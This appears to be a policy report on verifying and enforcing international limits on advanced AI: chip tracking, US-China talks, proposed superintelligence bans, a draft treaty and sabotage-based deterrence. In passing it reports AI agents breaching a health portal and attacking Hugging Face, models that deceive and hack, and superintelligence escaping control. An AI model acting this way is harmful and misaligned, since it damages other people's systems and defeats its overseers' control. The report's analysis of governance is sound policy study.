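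A better training method may start as one person's idea, take a few dozen chips to test and fit into a few pages of code, which leaves inspectors almost nothing to count. They could track where leading AI researchers work, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include this. Such tracking would also show only who is doing research, not what they have found.

AI agents make limits even harder to verify. An agent that designs experiments uses a model rather than training one, so a power probe would probably classify its work as ordinary use. An inspector would have to read what the agents write to learn whether they are answering customers or designing the next model, and the developer wants to keep that text secret. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models would therefore be much harder to enforce between rival states than inside one country with embedded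 evaluators.

Inspectors could still look for a banned method in large training runs if they could re-run samples and examine the code. They would probably miss the small experiments that came first, and would depend mainly on interviews, informants and spies to find them. Scher and Thiergart count progress in algorithms among the core difficulties of verification.

### What carries over from nuclear inspection

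The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Those states declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. A chip register could work in much the same way. Baker and colleagues also cite the nuclear practice of presuming that a state that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules.

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA sought wider access to places that states had not declared. An inspectorate for AI would need such access from the start.

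Physics makes nuclear limits easier to verify than limits on AI. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up much later by wiping a cloth along a wall, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about threefold each year. An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model has been copied, because the original is still there. AI chips also serve a huge number of ordinary customers, so inspectors would be working within a commercial industry.

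The IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the strongest powers. Cold War arms control is a closer precedent in this respect. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The inspectors checked what left the plant but could not move freely inside it. Network taps at the edge of a data centre would apply the same principle, but a model would be easier to smuggle out because it can fit on a pocket-sized drive, while a missile needs a large vehicle.

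### Chip tracking and prototypes in 2026

The most practical progress in 2026 came from American efforts to stop chip smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the main technique. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in mainland China.

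Engineers have demonstrated location verification on H100 chips, but the method fails if somebody extracts a chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its own hardware characteristics instead in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, but have tested the idea only on a small scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining these signals with a few physical inspections.

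The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 3, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

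The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) must use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Customers install the software themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, so it is better suited to catching a dishonest reseller than a hostile government.

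A location check also can't show who is using a chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. A chip in Malaysia could pass every check while training a Chinese company's model. The American bill covers only exported chips, so China would learn nothing from it about what happens in the United States. For a treaty, both countries would have to submit their own chips to a system that neither controlled.

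More ambitious devices will take longer. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant processor in under two years and then fit it beside existing chips. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed that family of devices as needing research and development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, though others would need major investment first. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If the United States and China wanted an agreement now, they could begin by letting each other's inspectors count chips and confirm that some were switched off.

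## Bans on superintelligence, treaties and deterrence

Governments could use chip counts and inspections to enforce a limit on AI, but first they would have to agree on one. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They had also pledged to keep humans involved in some military decisions, but they had not agreed to limit AI development. Campaigners and researchers want much stronger measures, including a worldwide ban.

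### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, where they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November, and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published versions of these commitments, which are almost identical. Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

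The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian health portal in June had breached a Chinese one, the Chinese government might have mistaken it for an American attack. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a breach wasn't deliberate. But the published terms don't define an incident or specify who will answer the other government's call.

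The channel could also fail when both sides need it most. China suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and contacts stayed limited after the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A government can also only pass on what it knows, so in July 2026 the US government couldn't have explained the attack on Hugging Face until OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

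In early November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the talks would cover methods of testing models as well as the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this pledge. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control. In 2024 President Biden and Xi made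 a narrower pledge, which the White House put in writing, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether the November session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place. The first session was part of trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides had confirmed the second for November 27. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that it happened. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

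A more ambitious dialogue could discuss common rules. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could enforce the same requirement on its own companies, without foreign inspectors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks anything like an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two countries also continue to compete while they talk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

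### Appeals at the United Nations

On September 21, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). The same day, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" on September 22. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

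Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The US refusal matters more than most countries' would because the leading developers are American, and a declaration by 22 other countries does not legally bind them. The United States can also veto any binding Security Council resolution.

Those countries do control their own markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A company might ignore one small country that did this, but a large group would be much harder to ignore. Even then, exclusion affects only what a company sells, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale.

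British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt an AI safety "pact" at its summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report. Few people know what the pact would contain, and Burnham would need both American and Chinese consent. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in the same year as the summit.

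### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it within weeks, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people with views as different as Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

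The first condition is mainly about misalignment. The second also covers the harm that an obedient superintelligence could do, since people might reasonably refuse a safe machine that took their jobs and political influence. But the statement doesn't say who would decide whether either condition had been met. Scientists would also have to reach their consensus from theory and weaker models, because building a superintelligence to test would break the ban. Some might never be satisfied. Supporters can reply that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to take the risk.

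In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Another Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, VOA reports. Trump opposes rules that would "control or stifle" the technology and could veto such a bill.

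An American ban would bind most of the leading developers but not those in other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### How a law can define something that doesn't exist

A useful ban on superintelligence has to prohibit some step that comes before the system exists. If a law defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and banned only that, prosecutors could prove a violation only after somebody had built it.

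Governments have banned technologies before they came into regular use. Britain passed its Human Reproductive Cloning Act in 2001, when nobody had cloned a person. The act made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. A doctor can't do that by accident and would have little doubt about whether it had happened. A 1995 protocol banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently before any army had made them a standard weapon. The protocol left range-finders and other military lasers legal.

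No step in AI research is as easy to recognise. The Sanders–Casar approach of listing dangerous traits has the problem raised in Reason's headline. Current models can already deceive people, break into computers and write much of the code for their successors. A law that describes such traits broadly would ban products already on sale, but developers could design around a narrow description.

Casar's narrower ban is closer to the cloning law because it would prohibit an activity. But AI already does a large part of AI research, so the law would have to specify how much is allowed. A company could keep one employee to approve every decision its models made and argue that people were still in charge. A regulator would have to check whether that employee ever rejected anything.

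A compute threshold is easier to apply, but legislators would need to let an agency lower it as training methods improve. Lowering it would make some lawful activity criminal, and many legislatures would hesitate to give officials that power. A workable ban would probably still need both a threshold and an agency able to change it.

### A draft treaty with a very low limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about misaligned superintelligence, wrote its draft agreement in November 2025 to show how a prohibition could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states, and a technical body would coordinate the limits and inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft, think most other countries would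 join once the United States and China had. They estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

The draft has two thresholds for training compute.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

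Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of that size could reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, but would need almost five years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took roughly four and five times as much compute as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and the parties could change it later.

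A compute limit alone would not work for long. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with a permitted run after about 15 months. After six years, a permitted run could do what takes 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, for example by finding a new way to train one model across many small, scattered clusters. Governments would enforce these restrictions through national law, interviews and whistleblowers, which are much less reliable than counting chips.

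If a country refused to comply, the coalition would first use economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If those failed, it would disrupt the country's project. These measures could work against a small country, but sanctions would do much less against the United States or China. If either of them cheated, the other's most credible response would be to restart its own training, which would end the agreement.

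Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. The halt might last decades. They don't think governments have the political will for the full agreement today, and they propose building up to it in stages.

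### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a country close to building a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, either by using the system against them or by losing control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and if every country expected this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

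A rival would start with spying. It might then recruit an insider to spoil a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because large data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend. To make it safer, they propose that governments state in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres away from cities, and let others see enough to distinguish ordinary AI services from a bid for superintelligence.

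The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time and are able to stop it. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to a country and costs 20. If rivals notice it in time in 60 percent of cases and stop it in half of those, they stop it 30 percent of the time. The country would still get back 70 on average for its 20. Unless the sabotage also does other damage, rivals would have to stop the project more than 80 percent of the time to make it a bad investment.

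Noticing rapid AI progress in time to respond could be very difficult. If AI agents began improving one another quickly inside an existing data centre, satellite images would show nothing new. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could estimate the recent speedup only very roughly. A foreign intelligence service would have less evidence and might have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

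In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, criticise the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack first, on the suspicion that a computer program might soon become too powerful. Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is near won't take that risk, and those who overestimate a rival's progress might start a war needlessly.

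Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a threat can deter without being certain. Countries already hack one another without going to war, and quietly sabotaging a training run might not cause a worse crisis. But a country that blames its failed run on a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve, so quiet sabotage works mainly by delaying the country rather than deterring it.

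Sabotage can also make the target more determined. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a much larger and more secret weapons programme. A government that expected sabotage might move its AI project underground, where inspectors would also have trouble finding it.

MAIM is still the most likely restraint if talks fail, because it doesn't require countries to agree to it or trust each other. But if sabotage fails, MAIM does nothing to make a superintelligence safe. Wang himself wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a vastly superior superintelligence, according to VOA.

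### One national project or one shared project

A government could instead take charge of building superintelligence. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A single national project would end the race between American companies. It could also protect its models with military security and use more of its lead to work on safety.

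A single national project to build superintelligence would not end the race with other countries and could make it worse. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a project partly because China would see it as an attempt to dominate the world. The project might not stay secret. Soviet spies copied the Manhattan Project's designs, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Inside the country, a president who wanted a personally loyal AI would need to control only one organisation.

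In a joint project, several countries would build advanced AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution that would be the only one allowed to develop it. Member countries would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. If this worked, no country would need to fear that another would build it first, and researchers could take as long as they needed.

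The members of a joint AI project would have to verify that nobody was running a rival project, so they would face all the practical problems of a ban. They would also have to agree on what the AI should do and who could use it. One of their own staff might also steal the technology. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a contractor to a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company, took its centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

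In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A joint AI project would face the same dispute over timing, because the leading country would have to share its best models or stop improving them before it could be sure it could trust its partners.

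### Four strategies compared

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The paper's main concerns are loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. The table pairs each strategy with the problem that seems most likely to make it fail.

| Strategy | What governments do | Most likely problem |
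|---|---|---|
| Light touch | Leave development mostly to competing companies | Companies cut safety work to keep up, and dangerous models spread |
| Threat of sabotage | Slow one another's projects by spying and attack | A hidden project succeeds, or a mistaken attack starts a war |
| US national project | The United States races to build advanced AI and then controls it worldwide | Rivals react with force, or the project loses control of its own system |
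| Off switch and halt | Build the means to stop dangerous development, then stop together | Countries never agree to stop, or one of them cheats |

Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, conclude that only the last strategy avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Their conclusion depends heavily on their doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time. Someone who thinks alignment is likely to succeed could reasonably prefer light regulation with good monitoring, and would worry more about the downsides of a halt.

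The "off switch" consists of the laws, chip records and inspection methods that governments would need in order to stop quickly. It is easier to defend than the halt because governments could build it without deciding whether to use it. Similarly, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools to slow down before anyone had agreed to do so.

### Would a ban help an authoritarian rival?

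Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Those companies would lose their lead within months under a ban that bound only the United States, but more slowly under a treaty that bound both countries, or not at all if China stopped too.

The remaining danger is that a country cheats. With 10,000 hidden H100s, it could pass MIRI's upper limit in three days. Its rival would still have its own chips and engineers, and could resume training once it found out. The cheater would gain most if its rival learned of the project only after the project had succeeded. The treaty therefore depends heavily on inspections, and neither country is likely to sign before it trusts them.

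Supporters of a ban also reply that it hardly matters which country builds a superintelligence first if it would probably escape its makers' control. But if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, a democracy that stopped would have given up a large advantage for nothing. The argument about China therefore depends partly on how likely misalignment is.

### Surveillance, and the countries left out

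MIRI's chip limit would mostly require companies that can afford half a million dollars of specialised hardware to let inspectors in. It would not affect laptops or games consoles. The limits on research would be much more intrusive, because officials would have to know what scientists were working on and stop some of them from publishing.

American law already restricts research on nuclear weapons. Since 1946 it has treated certain information about their design as secret, even when a private citizen works it out from public sources. In 1979 a court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A government can restrict such research for decades, but it can't count on keeping an idea from spreading. If better AI training methods spread, smaller clusters would become dangerous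 and the coalition would have to watch many more people.

The draft also gives two countries most of the power. India or Brazil might see it as a way for the United States and China to stop everyone else from catching up. Many countries made the same complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their weapons. Nearly all of them signed anyway, partly for access to civilian nuclear technology and partly so that their neighbours would sign too. Scher and colleagues propose similar benefits, including security and access to AI computing for permitted uses. A country with little chance of building frontier AI would gain protection from the race and give up little. India, which never signed the nuclear treaty, would give up more.

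### Which treaties have worked

In *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently did what their makers intended, but most others did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed likely to make those other treaties more effective. A mechanism for settling complaints or a promise to report progress was not enough. These findings are averages, though, and several treaties on dangerous technologies did part of what their makers wanted.

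| Treaty | What it achieved | Where it fell short, or what helped |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Stopped a race to build battleships | Navies built more cruisers instead, and Japan withdrew at the end of 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left |
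| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly every country has renounced these weapons | It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection | The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Ended almost all production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Industry had substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out |

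The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging example for AI. Its trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join, and an AI coalition could similarly refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. That threat would be strong as long as a few companies make nearly all of the best chips. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals the protocol restricted, whereas nothing would fully replace superintelligence for a government that wants power over its rivals. Narrower AI systems for medicine or engineering could provide some of its economic benefits.

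Research on arms control is less encouraging. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and civilian industry uses it widely. AI has both features. An inspector who sees enough of a data centre to detect cheating may also see commercial secrets or military work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Vaynman argue that many agreements fail because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would leave the other more vulnerable.

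A superintelligence treaty might also have to meet a higher standard than any of these. The world survived the Soviet biological weapons programme and North Korea's bomb, but one successful violation of a superintelligence treaty might end human control over AI. A treaty that eventually collapses could still be worth having, depending on how much time alignment research needs. The naval treaty lasted about 14 years, which is far longer than the one or two extra years Amodei hopes for, but perhaps too short for Scher and colleagues, who think the work could take decades.
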